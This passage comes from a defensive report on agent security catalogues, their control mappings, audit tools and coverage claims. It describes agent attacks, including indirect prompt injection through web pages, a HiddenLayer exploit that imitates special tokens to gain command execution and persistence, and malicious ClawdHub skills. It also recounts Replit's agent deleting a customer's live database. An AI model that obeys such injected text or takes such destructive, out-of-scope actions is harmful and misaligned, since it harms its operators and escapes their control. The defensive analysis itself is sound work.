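| LS-01: secrets protected at rest | Yes | | Yes | L1 |
| GEN-01: security by default | | Yes | | L1 |

The three lists contain seven controls in total, and no control is in all three. Part of the difference arises because the Top 10 entry, "Prompt Injection → Tool Misuse", also covers tool abuse, which AATT lists as a separate type (E4). Adding E4's controls to C1's brings in TB-01, but session isolation and security by default are still missing.

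The choice of list matters most at L1, the lowest of OSSASAI's three assurance levels, meant for a single operator with a local agent. According to the control catalogue, LS-01 is the only one of AATT's three controls for prompt injection that applies at L1. AATT's quick-reference table lists only TB-02 and ID-01 as primary controls for prompt injection, neither of which applies at L1. The Top 10 lists three controls that do.

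LS-01 is a poor substitute for the other controls. Its recommended permission setting stops other accounts on the computer from reading the credential file, but an agent running under the owner's account could still read it. LS-01 also recommends encryption and the operating system's password store, which could help more, but none of these measures stops the agent from following the hidden instruction.

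TB-02's own page and the catalogue both apply the control from L2, but OSSASAI's *Assurance Levels* makes it mandatory at L1. The catalogue's L1 list is supposed to have ten mandatory controls but has only nine, so TB-02 may be the missing one. If so, an L1 operator who follows AATT would at least have to approve risky actions such as running shell commands or sending email.

### One list for several variants

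AATT assigns controls to a whole type of threat rather than to each variant, so a control may help against only some of the variants. For prompt injection, one such control is ID-01, which OSSASAI's *Identity & Session* defines as requiring strangers to go through pairing or be on an approved list before the agent does anything significant for them. This could stop a direct injection (C1.1) from a stranger, but it does little against an indirect injection (C1.2) when an approved user asks the agent to read a malicious web page.

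A control may work against one variant of an attack but not another. Signed artifacts (SC-03) can reveal tampering with a legitimate plugin (S1.2), but they are weaker against a malicious plugin whose name closely resembles a legitimate one (S1.1), because the attacker can sign it too. Similarly, redacting logs (LS-02) keeps credentials out of logs (E3.3) but does not prevent the theft of a live session token (E3.4).

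A link to the whole type therefore means only that the control helps with at least one variant. Linking each of AATT's 84 variants separately would take more work, but GenSecAI could name the exceptions in a short note beside the existing code.

### Possible causes of the mismatches

Outdated control numbers could explain some of the odd links. GenSecAI writes in the version history that it reorganised some controls after earlier drafts, and parts of the documentation are out of date. *Assurance Levels* still gives the total as 24 controls and calls NS-03 "Egress Filtering", although NS-03 now covers the security of API endpoints. OSSASAI's *L3 Deployment* still gives 23 as the expected number of passing controls. The six attacks under LS-01 would also make more sense if LS-01 had once been a control on the integrity of stored data, though no published record confirms this.

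However, the lists can't all be unchanged from the previous version, because they cite GEN-02, GEN-05 and SC-03, which GenSecAI added in version 0.2.0. Someone may have only partly updated them.

The layout may also have played a role. Eighteen of the 21 types have exactly three controls, and most have exactly four variants. A writer who wanted three controls for each attack could have left out a good fourth. The standard template for a control has fields for Top 10 numbers and STRIDE categories but none for AATT codes, which makes mistakes easier to miss.

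Users should look up each control before relying on its mapping to an attack. At a minimum, they should also map data exfiltration to TB-04, sandbox escape to TB-03 and credential exposure to LS-01.

Users should be equally careful with the risk score in GenSecAI's threat model. The score is the probability of an attack multiplied by its impact and by one minus the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the sum of each control's coverage times its strength, divided by the total number of controls. AATT's links don't include coverage or strength, so users have to supply both.

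The formula can also show a higher remaining risk when an operator adds a control. Suppose the total is the number of controls in place, and an operator has one control with full coverage and a strength of 0.9. The effectiveness is 0.9, which leaves 10% of the risk. Adding a second control with full coverage and a strength of 0.3 lowers the average to 0.6 and raises the calculated remaining risk to 40%, even though the first control works as well as before.

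### What researchers have measured

Truong-Le and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether controls work. They extracted 452 safeguards and 660 links between safeguards and attacks from their 98 sources.

| Result | Links | Share of tested links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 32 | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Partial | 107 | 38.5% | 16.2% |
| Limited | 139 | 50.0% | 21.1% |
| Not evaluated | 382 | – | 57.9% |

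Researchers had tested the safeguard against the linked attack in 278 cases, or 42.1%. Half of those tests found only limited protection, and fewer than one link in 20 has a strong test result. In SAF-MCP, more than half of the mitigations are rated High and none is rated Low. The two scales measure different things, but the contrast is another reason to distrust percentages that aren't backed by tests.

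The safeguards also concentrate on the early stages of an attack.

| Type of control | What it does | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Keeps malicious content or tools out | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Identifies suspicious content or behaviour | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limits the damage from a successful attack | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Removes or repairs what the attacker changed | 14 | 3.1% |
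| Recovery | Supports the response after an incident | 2 | 0.4% |

The shortage of corrective and recovery controls is a problem for attacks whose effects persist. If an agent has copied a poisoned memory into a report and another agent has read that report, deleting the original memory doesn't undo the damage. Someone has to find the copies, replace any stolen credentials and warn the people who received the report.

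The figure of two partly reflects how Truong-Le and colleagues defined their categories. They include logging and audit trails in their definition of recovery, but they also name audit logging as a detective safeguard. A log that serves both purposes could easily be counted in the larger detective group. Even if several such cases were counted as recovery instead, that category would remain small.

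The catalogues have a similar gap in corrective and recovery controls. SAF-MCP has no type for them, and its advice on response amounts to keeping logs and having incident procedures. OSSASAI's LS-04 control requires a way to delete sensitive sessions, which might help clear poisoned ones, but it is one of the eight controls that AATT links to no attack.

### How far the coders agreed about safeguards

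The review's two coders agreed less about safeguards than about attacks. For each safeguard, they recorded an enforcement target, the part of the system the safeguard directly acts on. They chose the same target for 63 of the 154 safeguards (40.91%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.37, compared with 0.75 for the attack class.

These figures imply that the coders would have agreed on only about 6% of the targets by chance, which suggests that they had many targets to choose from. Having more options makes exact agreement harder. Some safeguards also have no obvious single target. For example, a filter that checks retrieved documents could count as protecting the document store, the agent's context or the model. This uncertainty affects control mappings because people who disagree about where a safeguard acts may also disagree about which attacks it can stop.

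The coders agreed on the type of control for 69.09% of 165 safeguards, but kappa was only 0.41. The implied chance agreement is nearly half because most safeguards are either preventive or detective. The split between the five types is therefore less certain than the percentages in the table suggest.

Truong-Le and colleagues do not report a kappa for the ratings of strong, partial and limited. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard "meaningfully" reduces an attack's success, so the boundary between partial and limited deserves little weight. The finding that strong results are rare is more reliable, because many ratings would have to change to overturn it.

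### Why these counts don't measure deployed protection

The review counts distinct safeguards and links in publications, not systems that use them. A sandbox that protects a million users and a filter that exists only in a research prototype each add one safeguard to the total. A company therefore can't conclude from the review that its agents have strong protection against 11.5% of attacks.

Researchers' choices about what to test can also affect the ratings. In a paper about a new attack, they often test existing defences to show that the attack gets past them, which tends to produce ratings of "limited". In a paper about a new defence, they may choose attacks that the defence can handle, which has the opposite effect. The review combines both kinds of paper, and one paper can contribute several links, so the 278 results are not independent.

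Most companies use several controls at once, while many experiments test one at a time. An agent with a weak filter, few permissions and no access to secrets may be fairly safe even though each control has gaps. A control can protect less in deployment than in the published experiment if someone configures it badly or allows exceptions.

To measure deployed protection, researchers would need a sample of working agents, a record of the controls on each, and the results of the same attacks against all of them. Truong-Le and colleagues say their findings reflect the available evaluation evidence rather than how effective safeguards are everywhere.

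### The case for untested links

If catalogues included only tested links, the review's list would shrink from 660 to 278 and lose much useful advice. People are building agents now and have to choose permissions, tools and logs before anyone has tested every combination. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) launched its agentic Top 10, it argued that the response to these risks "must match the pace of innovation".

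Sometimes the reasoning for a control is strong enough to act on without a trial. An agent that can't send data out of a system can't post a stolen password to an attacker's website, however persuasive the hidden instruction is. An operator needs to check that the restriction works, but doesn't need to test hundreds of prompts to see why it helps. Requiring such tests would favour text filters, which are easy to score on a set of attacks, over structural limits that may protect better.

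A drawback of these mappings is that people can take a link between an attack and a control to mean that the control stops the attack. OSSASAI's Top 10 table has a "Coverage" column that marks nine failure modes "Direct" and the tenth "Indirect". The labels appear to describe how closely the controls relate to each problem, but a manager could easily take "direct coverage" to mean that the problem is under control.

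Labelling untested links "relevant, not tested" would prevent most of this confusion. Maintainers could also give a one-sentence reason for each link, as ATT&CK does. Once someone tests a link, the maintainers could replace the label with the result and add the attack variant, the agent and model, the control's settings, the tester and the date. They should also record whether the attacker could adapt to the control, since a filter that stops a fixed set of prompts may fail against someone who keeps rewriting them.

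The label for indirect prompt injection (AATT-C1.2) and TB-04 might read, "This control is relevant but has not been tested. It limits where a hijacked agent can send data but does not stop the agent from following hidden instructions."

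## How catalogues are used in threat models, testing, audits and compliance

A control marked "relevant, not tested" becomes more useful once someone tests it on a particular system. For example, a company of eight developers might have one coding agent, running on an office server that they reach over the company network. The agent can read and edit a private repository, run the project's tests, open web pages and propose changes for a developer to review. It holds an access token for the repository and keeps no memory between sessions.

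Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published *Securing Agentic AI* on 17 June 2026, after a ten-week public consultation, as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The guidance's examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

CSA starts from what the agent can do. A system's owner maps the agent's workflow, looks for points where an attacker could exploit it, and chooses controls for each stage of development. The examples cover different levels of autonomy, which matters for a coding agent because one that merges its own changes, rather than only proposing them, leaves a developer no chance to catch a bad one first.

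### Choosing entries for the threat model

In a typical task, the agent reads the repository, looks up documentation online, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes the change. Outsiders can put text in front of it through web pages and third-party packages. Data can leave through changes to the repository, test code that opens its own network connections, and web requests, since the agent could include a password in a URL it requests.

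The company can then look for a catalogue entry for each step.

| Step | What could go wrong | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a web page | Hidden text redirects the agent | AATT-C1.2, indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051 in ATLAS) |
| Installing a package | The package contains hostile code | Compromised dependencies, in AATT's supply chain category |
| Reading local files | The agent picks up the repository token | AATT-E3.2, reading credential files |
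| Running tests | Code reaches the rest of the server | AATT-E5, sandbox escape |
| Requesting a page | Source code or the token leaves the company | AATT-E1, data exfiltration |
| Proposing a change | The new code contains a backdoor | Malicious code in generated files, in AATT's persistence category |

The company can leave out memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents, because this agent has no lasting memory and works alone. It should write down those reasons so that it knows which decision to reopen if a developer later turns on a memory feature.

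Working through the workflow and reading the catalogue catch different omissions. A developer might not think of a package's documentation as an attack route before reading about it in a catalogue. Someone who only reads AATT could overlook an agent that misunderstands a request and deletes a colleague's branch, with no attacker involved. ATX-1 is a better source for that kind of failure.

### From entries to tests

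To turn an entry into a test, the company needs a starting situation, a harmless stand-in for the attack and a definition of failure. For indirect injection, it could put up a web page that looks like software documentation and contains an instruction to send a decoy password to a test server. A developer then gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it to the page.

The tester should record separately whether the agent opened the page, whether it tried to follow the instruction, and whether the decoy arrived. If the agent never opened the page, the test does not measure its resistance to injection. If the agent tried to send the decoy and a network rule blocked it, the containment worked but the agent was still hijacked, which a single "pass" would hide.

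One attempt isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Even ten attempts have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing an attack that works one time in ten. The company should also try the instruction in a code comment, a package's documentation and the error message from a failing test. These placements also count as AATT-C1.2, but a filter that scans only web pages would miss them.

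GenSecAI's assessment guide has similar manual checks for other controls. For session isolation (ID-02), a tester opens two sessions and checks whether information passes between them. For approval gates (TB-02), the tester attempts a risky operation and confirms that an approval prompt appears. A useful further test would be to refuse approval and see whether the agent still carries out the operation.

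### Controls and assurance levels

OSSASAI's three assurance levels determine which controls an operator must have, and GenSecAI gives a procedure for choosing a level. An agent needs L3 if it handles regulated data or is exposed to the public internet. Otherwise, it needs L2 if it is on a local network, has more than one user, handles confidential data or must meet a standard such as ISO 27001. L1 is enough only for a local agent with a single user, no confidential data and no regulatory requirements. The company's agent needs L2 because it meets three of the L2 conditions: it has eight users, handles private code and is connected to a network.

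The number of mandatory controls depends on which OSSASAI page the company reads.

| Level | Mandatory controls in *Assurance Levels* | Mandatory controls in the control catalogue | Assessment by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7 | 9 | Optional |
| L2 | 19, of which 17 are named | 23 | Recommended |
| L3 | 23, of which 21 are named | 27 | Required |

The two unnamed controls at L2 appear to be memory safety (LS-03) and plugin trust (SC-01), since adding them makes each domain's total correct. Most of the remaining difference comes from controls that GenSecAI added in version 0.2.0 without updating *Assurance Levels*. The pages also differ on formal verification, with two of the three controls mandatory at L3 in *Assurance Levels* but all three optional in the catalogue. The company would do best to follow the catalogue, which matches the current version, and to name the version and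 page in its records.

The procedure also has a gap that affects coding agents. A developer who runs the same agent alone on a laptop, with code that isn't confidential, needs only L1. L1 doesn't require sandboxing (TB-03) or outbound data controls (TB-04), although the agent reads the same web pages and could be hijacked in the same way. "Network exposure" in the procedure refers to who can connect to the agent, not whose text it reads.

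GenSecAI's longer table of criteria includes the agent's tools and autonomy, and unrestricted tools would put the laptop in L3. But GenSecAI also lists personal coding assistants as typical L1 systems. A solo developer should probably adopt TB-03 and TB-04 whatever the level.

Both controls are mandatory for the company. It can run tests in a sandbox that has no access to the token, limit the agent's permissions to one repository, and require a developer's approval before any change takes effect. Outbound traffic is harder to control, because an agent that may open any web page can also send data to any website. The company could allow connections only to its code host, its package registry and the documentation sites it uses, though the agent could still send data out through the code host.

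### What the audit script checks

GenSecAI provides a script, ossasai-audit.sh, that inspects an agent's set-up and reports a result for each control. Version 0.1.0 checked only four of the 24 controls then in the standard and passed the rest without checking them. In an audit of all 24, an agent could therefore fail all four checks and still pass 20 controls, or 83%.

GenSecAI corrected this in version 0.2.0. According to OSSASAI's version history, the script now has a check for each of the 30 controls and returns FAIL for any it can't verify. It can also return WARN or SKIP. GenSecAI also fixed a related fault in its GitHub workflow, which used to create a dummy results file when an audit failed. The workflow now stops a build by default when the agent doesn't comply.

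The old score counted missing evidence as a pass, so a company's score could fall sharply after this update even if its agent hadn't changed, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

Some controls still have to be checked by a person. GenSecAI's catalogue lists administrator authentication (CP-02) and formal verification as manual checks, and the assessment guide lists the planted-memory test (LS-03) as manual too.

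GenSecAI also publishes a sample job that runs the script whenever someone changes the code. The company should adjust it in three places:

- The job blocks a change only when the count of failures is above zero, so a control with a partial result doesn't block anything.
- It keeps reports for 90 days, but L2 requires operators to keep audit results for a year.
- It downloads the latest copy of the script on every run. Results can change when GenSecAI edits the script, and anyone who gains control of that file can run code on the company's build server. The company should review one version and keep using it, as OSSASAI's own control on pinning (SC-02) suggests.

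The overall score also needs careful interpretation. In GenSecAI's sample report, 14 of 19 controls pass, three fail, one is partial and one doesn't apply, for a score of 73.7%. Leaving out the control that doesn't apply would raise the score to 77.8% without making the agent any safer. Each control also counts equally, so a missing block on outbound data lowers the score no more than a much less serious gap.

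### Recording the evidence

GenSecAI follows one failure in the sample report, TB-04, from discovery to repair. The script finds that the list of approved outbound addresses is empty. The assessor records the control's code, the configuration file, the severity and the person responsible for the repair. The repair is complete when the list contains approved domains and the system blocks and logs all other requests.

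The assessor then runs the script again. The assessor also tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, because a list can exist in a settings file without anything enforcing it. For the coding agent, the assessor repeats this attempt from inside the test code, since tests may connect to the internet without using the agent's web tool.

The company's record should include the date, the raw logs, and the versions of the agent and model. GenSecAI requires a full reassessment after a security incident and a review of the assessment's scope after a major release. The company should also run new injection tests when the model changes, even if its own software stays the same.

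At the end, the company publishes a conformance statement. It may assess itself at L1 and L2, so a customer who reads "OSSASAI L2 conformant" should check who did the assessment. GenSecAI's sample statement counts all 19 controls as implemented, although one is a substitute in which staff compare file hashes by hand because the automatic check isn't ready. The sample discloses this, but someone who reads only "19 of 19" in a summary would miss it. Anyone who copies the template should correct the expiry date, which is the same as the issue date.

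### How one test per technique produces full coverage

Suppose the company tests five AATT types: prompt injection, data exfiltration, credential exposure, tool abuse and sandbox escape. Each has four variants, and the company runs one test per type. The agent passes three of the five tests.

| Measure | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Types tested | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Types whose test the agent passed | 3 of 5 | 60% |
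| Variants tested | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Variants whose test the agent passed | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The company could truthfully report 100% coverage. A heatmap (a grid of techniques coloured by coverage) would be entirely green if green meant "tested", even though 15 of the 20 variants had no test. The same could happen across all of AATT, where 21 tests, one for each type, would cover every type but only 21 of the 84 variants.

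Testing every variant isn't necessarily the best use of time. This agent constantly reads web pages, so ten different tests of indirect injection may be more useful than ten tests spread across unlikely attacks. But ten tests of one variant raise the percentage no more than one test does, so a team trying to raise its score has a reason to test many variants lightly instead of testing the likely ones thoroughly.

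Some software treats coverage as the chance of stopping an attack. ServiceNow's *Technique mitigation coverage definitions* (2026), part of its business software documentation, rates coverage of 1–20% of an ATT&CK technique as "Poor" and defines this as controls that can prevent an attack in 0 to 20 percent of scenarios. That definition makes sense if a team has tested a representative set of scenarios, but not if the team enters the share of recommended controls it has installed, because that share doesn't measure how often the controls prevent attacks.

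### A vendor's coverage map

Gray Swan's *Atlas map* (2026) is a typical coverage claim. Gray Swan sells security testing and filtering for AI systems, and the map, published in February, shows how its three products relate to MITRE ATLAS. The headline figure is direct coverage of 13 of 14 tactics (93%). The figure is 83% for "key techniques" and 43% for the agentic additions to ATLAS from October 2025 (six of 14).

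The last figure is the most relevant to a company with a coding agent, and it is less than half the headline figure. Counting by tactic inflates the total because each tactic contains many techniques. The 83% also depends on which of the 66 techniques on the map count as key.

Gray Swan defines "direct" coverage as automated and ready for production, which doesn't measure how often a product catches or stops an attack. Gray Swan sells both testing and filtering products, and its map combines them, so it may be able to test for a covered technique but not block it. A buyer should ask which product covers the technique, which variants it handles, and how it performed on attacks and harmless text.

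The map is also out of date, with 14 tactics where the current ATLAS has 16. If the same products covered neither of the two additional tactics, the headline figure would fall from 93% to 81%.

### Measuring depth and quality

In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary computer security. She accepts that heatmaps are easy to communicate and useful for seeing where detection content has been mapped. But a rule tagged with a technique may not detect it reliably, may miss some of the ways to carry it out, and may rely on data that can't distinguish an attack from normal activity.

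MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposes two additional measures. Implementation coverage is how many of the ways to carry out a technique the rules address. Detection quality is how well the rules work, including their precision and their robustness (how hard they are to evade).

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried this on 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and found that their ATT&CK tags alone didn't reveal the depth or quality of detection. In a second case study, based on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, high technique coverage again hid gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the rules. Both studies are of Windows, but the problem is probably worse for agents, because an attacker can reword a hidden instruction in many ways.

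The coding company could apply the idea without special software. It would list web pages, code comments, package documentation and error messages as four rows under indirect injection. For each row, it would record whether its logs capture the text, how many test attacks its detector caught and how many harmless texts it flagged, which would give an engineer more information than one green square.

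### Crosswalks and the limits of "related"

Customers and auditors often want evidence in the terms of a standard they already use. A crosswalk helps by linking entries in one framework to entries in another. But a link between two requirements that doesn't specify how they are related could mean that they are identical or that they merely share a topic.

A 2024 report from NIST on mapping standards to each other, IR 8477, includes five relations borrowed from set theory. If A and B are each a set of requirements:

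- A equals B if they contain the same requirements.
- A is a subset of B if everything in A is also in B, and B has more.
- A is a superset of B if A contains everything in B, and more.
- A intersects with B if they share something and each also has something of its own.
- A and B have no relation if they share nothing.

OSSASAI maps its outbound data control, TB-04, to SC-7(5) in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. SC-7(5) requires systems to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The relationship is best described as "intersects" because both controls restrict outbound traffic, but TB-04 also requires the redaction of secrets, and SC-7(5) also covers incoming traffic. A company that uses TB-04 can reuse its list of approved addresses as evidence for SC-7(5), but it must also show how it handles incoming connections.

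"Intersects" cannot be chained. Suppose three standards contain these requirements:

- A: approve outbound addresses, and log outbound traffic.
- B: log outbound traffic, and keep logs for a year.
- C: keep logs for a year, and delete user sessions on request.

A intersects with B because both require logging of outbound traffic, and B intersects with C because both require keeping logs for a year. A and C share no requirements, so meeting all of A does not meet any of C. If C also required approved addresses, as A does, then A and C would intersect, but their links to B would stay the same. Those links therefore can't establish how A relates to C.

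Some other chains do work:

| A to B | B to C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Superset | Intersects | They share at least something |
| Intersects | Subset | They share at least something |
| Subset | Intersects | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

This matters for SAF-MCP, which has several thousand links to NIST, EU and other texts. Someone might follow a link from an attack to a NIST control, then use another crosswalk to get from that control to an article of EU law. Unless both links have stated relations that can be chained, the result only suggests where to read. An attack also isn't a set of requirements, so linking it to a control means that the control helps against the attack, not that two rules overlap. No chain of such links can establish legal compliance.

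*Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), another OpenSSF project, is a set of security requirements for open-source software. It describes its links to other frameworks as references to related material, "not a functional connection", and says that progress on one framework doesn't necessarily mean progress on the other.

GenSecAI's *Standards Mapping* estimates that an operator at OSSASAI L2 achieves 78% coverage of NIST's moderate baseline, the set of SP 800-53 controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm, but it gives no method for the estimate. Its table links OSSASAI to only 32 different NIST controls and enhancements, while the moderate baseline has nearly 300. Even if all 32 were in the baseline and OSSASAI fully satisfied them, coverage would be about 11%. NIST withdrew one of the 32, SA-12, in the current revision and moved its content elsewhere.

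Individual links are doubtful too. GenSecAI marks verifying unknown contacts (ID-01) as "Full" coverage of two password security requirements in OWASP's standard for web applications, though pairing a new chat contact with an agent has little to do with passwords. An auditor should use this crosswalk to find requirements that may be relevant, then compare the control with each requirement before accepting any evidence.

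An overlay is a selection of NIST's SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system. It would let an operator find the relevant controls without a third party's crosswalk. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Because these were only plans, a company should check NIST's project page for the latest draft and its status before citing an agent overlay in an audit.

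### Who uses the catalogues

The clearest evidence of adoption is a record of someone using a catalogue in their work. For example, Microsoft tagged its findings on poisoned AI recommendations with ATLAS codes. ThreatQ added an ATLAS import to its product, which makes the catalogue available to customers but doesn't show how many of them use it. Gray Swan's map also uses ATLAS, but to describe products to buyers rather than to defend a particular agent.

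Contributing to a catalogue is weaker evidence that an organisation uses it. Companies such as CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped to expand ATLAS, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues credit hundreds of experts with shaping OWASP's agentic list. These contributors presumably think the work is useful, but their employers may not test their own agents against it. Referring to a catalogue is weaker evidence still. FINOS refers to three Agent Threat Rules, but this doesn't show that any bank runs them.

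Among public bodies, CSA Singapore has published detailed guidance on agents, developed with partners in government and industry. This is evidence that officials are interested in threat modelling for agents, but not that Singapore's agencies have adopted any of these catalogues or that companies have applied the addendum since June.

OSSASAI has the least evidence of adoption. GenSecAI names no adopters on the project's home page and lists one implementation profile, a guide to applying the standard to a particular product. The product is OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers. GenSecAI wrote the profile and states in its documentation, *OCSAS*, that OpenClaw "Does NOT know about OCSAS". It is normal for outsiders to write security guides for other people's software, but this profile is not evidence that OpenClaw's developers have adopted the standard.

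The profile is also much less demanding than the standard. GenSecAI estimates that an enterprise can set up L3 in 30 minutes by changing OpenClaw's settings. Under *Assurance Levels*, L3 also requires an independent assessment, an annual penetration test and formal verification, so the half-hour set-up may make an agent safer but doesn't by itself meet L3.

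## How well catalogues match the threats and incidents on record

A company can follow a catalogue carefully and still prepare for the wrong attacks if the entries don't match what happens to real agents. One way to test the match is to look for a real event behind each entry. Another is to check whether each known event fits an entry. A third, for catalogues that rank their entries, is to check whether the ranking reflects how often the attacks happen or how much harm they do.

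A catalogue can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A list with one famous incident under each heading has evidence for every entry but may have no place for most other incidents. A catalogue with the single heading "misuse of an agent" would cover almost every event but be too broad to be useful.

### The evidence behind each entry

MITRE gives each ATLAS technique a maturity label. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, for instance in a red-team exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in an actual incident.

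In February, MITRE (2026) published labels for more than a dozen techniques that apply to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. It labelled supply chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools "realized". It labelled most of the others only "demonstrated", including context poisoning, escape to the host computer and the theft of credentials from an agent's tools.

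MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is, but the proxy is rough because a technique that one attacker used once has the same label as one that attackers use every day. The labels also depend on which attacks MITRE has heard about. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported seem enough to make context poisoning "realized", at least if a company promoting itself counts as an attacker.

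OWASP gives examples instead of labels. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project released its agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos described the guidance as "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations". OWASP's accompanying announcement names an example for six of the ten risks:

- **Goal hijack:** EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot leak data
- **Tool misuse:** Amazon Q, a coding assistant
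- **Supply chain:** an exploit of GitHub's MCP server
- **Code execution:** AutoGPT, an early open-source agent
- **Memory poisoning:** an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini
- **Rogue agents:** Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's live database

Only the Amazon Q and Replit examples happened outside a researcher's test. Someone inserted a destructive prompt into a public release of Amazon Q, though Amazon reported no harm to customers. The Replit case had no attacker. Researchers found or demonstrated the other four, so "real-world" mainly describes the products involved.

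The other four OWASP risks have no example. Baek and colleagues found a similar gap in research when they examined 22 studies that attacked working agents and published code, prompts or other material. Most of the evidence concerned prompts, memory and tools, usually with a single agent, with less on complex multi-agent systems, human users and attacks that unfold over a long time. Baek and colleagues warn that this describes their selection, not all research. Still, three of the four risks without an example (insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust) fall within this gap, so those entries are probably based more on reasoning about how agents work than on observation.

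GenSecAI offers less evidence than either. It attributes its Top 10 of failure modes to incident analysis, but the threat model for OSSASAI cites four research papers, five standards or frameworks, and no incidents. One of the threat model's two worked scenarios is the web-page attack, which comes from a research paper. In the other, a user tells an agent a secret key, and a second user in the same session asks the agent which keys it has. GenSecAI cites no case for this scenario, although Asana had a similar failure of separation in 2025, when a fault let data cross between customers. The threat model calls for a new scenario after a security incident, so such cases could be added under its existing procedure.

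An attack can belong in a catalogue even if no incident involving it has been recorded. If maintainers waited for an incident before adding an entry, designers would get no warning until someone had been harmed. But readers need to know which entries are predictions, and the SAFE-MCP Team's label "not observed in production" is a good way to tell them.

### Four OpenClaw cases and seven new techniques

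In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE analysts tried to use an existing catalogue to describe four recent cases from a ten-day period.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, reached stored credentials, and prompted the agent into giving full control of its container | Real systems left exposed |
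| 26 January | Researchers put a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt on ClawdHub, a registry for OpenClaw add-ons | Proof of concept |
| 1 February | A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change OpenClaw's settings, escape its sandbox and run commands on the computer | Vulnerability (CVE-2026-25253) |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer, an AI security company, showed that a web page could turn the agent into a tool that an attacker controls remotely | Demonstration |

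The ClawdHub researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to give their skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.

The HiddenLayer case has the most steps that are specific to agents. The web page contains an indirect prompt injection that imitates the special tokens OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The model treats the text as a genuine instruction and calls a tool that can run any command. The resulting script adds the attacker's instructions to future system prompts, so they remain in later sessions. The attacker can then send new commands from a remote server.

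MITRE broke the cases into steps of this kind and compared them. The most common techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. MITRE also reported seven new techniques, almost two per case. Most of the technique names in its table, such as "Modify AI Agent Configuration", could apply to many agents, although MITRE calls the new techniques unique to OpenClaw.

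Seven additions suggest that ATLAS had real gaps at the start of the year, but some may only divide existing entries more finely, so the exact number of gaps is unclear. Cataloguing a technique also doesn't provide a defence against it. Mitigations were "still under investigation" for three techniques, including changing the agent's configuration, which was among the most common steps.

All four cases in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) came from researchers, so they don't support its claim that the team had deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". Researchers look for attacks that are new and easy to explain, while a criminal may be satisfied with a stolen password. The most common steps in these cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how OpenClaw can fail, but a poor guide to what criminals do most often.

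ATLAS now fits the four cases well because MITRE extended it to describe them. A fairer test would be to apply one fixed version to events that came after it.

### A registry in which every record fits

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports a much larger comparison with OWASP's list. The paper describes a public registry of incidents involving AI agents, run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI. All 451 records within the scope of OWASP's agentic list received at least one of its ten codes.

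The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the registry first removed records outside the list's scope. Records can also have several codes, so a coder never has to decide whether an awkward case belongs under a particular heading. The registry also wrote its own rules for applying the codes. Its rule for rogue agents (ASI10) covers any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, and explicitly includes agents that an adversary operates.

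That last addition also admits a very different kind of event. According to Claw Times, OWASP's round-up for early 2026 mapped eight incidents to its LLM and agentic lists. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies. Claude itself was not the target. Under the registry's rule, this incident could share a heading with an agent that deletes its owner's database unprompted, although the two call for different defences.

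Testing how well the headings fit would require two people to code the same new events independently and report how many fit only the broadest heading. A result of 451 out of 451 suggests that the OWASP list has no large gap, but it doesn't show that the headings separate events in a way that helps anyone respond to them.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

In March 2026, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 possible threats to multi-agent systems, rather than against past events. Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 for each threat, and 2 or 3 counted as coverage. OWASP's agentic material ranked first.

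| Result | Share of threats | Approximate number out of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, score of 2 or 3 | 65.3% | 126 |
| OWASP, direct coverage only | 14.5% | 28 |
| MITRE ATLAS, score of 2 or 3 | 52.8% | 102 |

By these figures, OWASP covers 126 threats, but about 98 of them, or more than three-quarters, only partially. It directly addresses about one in seven of all the threats, so the headline figure of 65.3% could easily give the impression that it deals with two-thirds of them.

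Nguyen and colleagues also use the word "coverage" inconsistently. They write that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of their nine threat categories, yet they give OWASP a total of 65.3%. If OWASP covered half or less of every category, its total could not exceed 50%, so they must be using a stricter measure in the first claim. The two claims would be compatible if the first counted only direct coverage.

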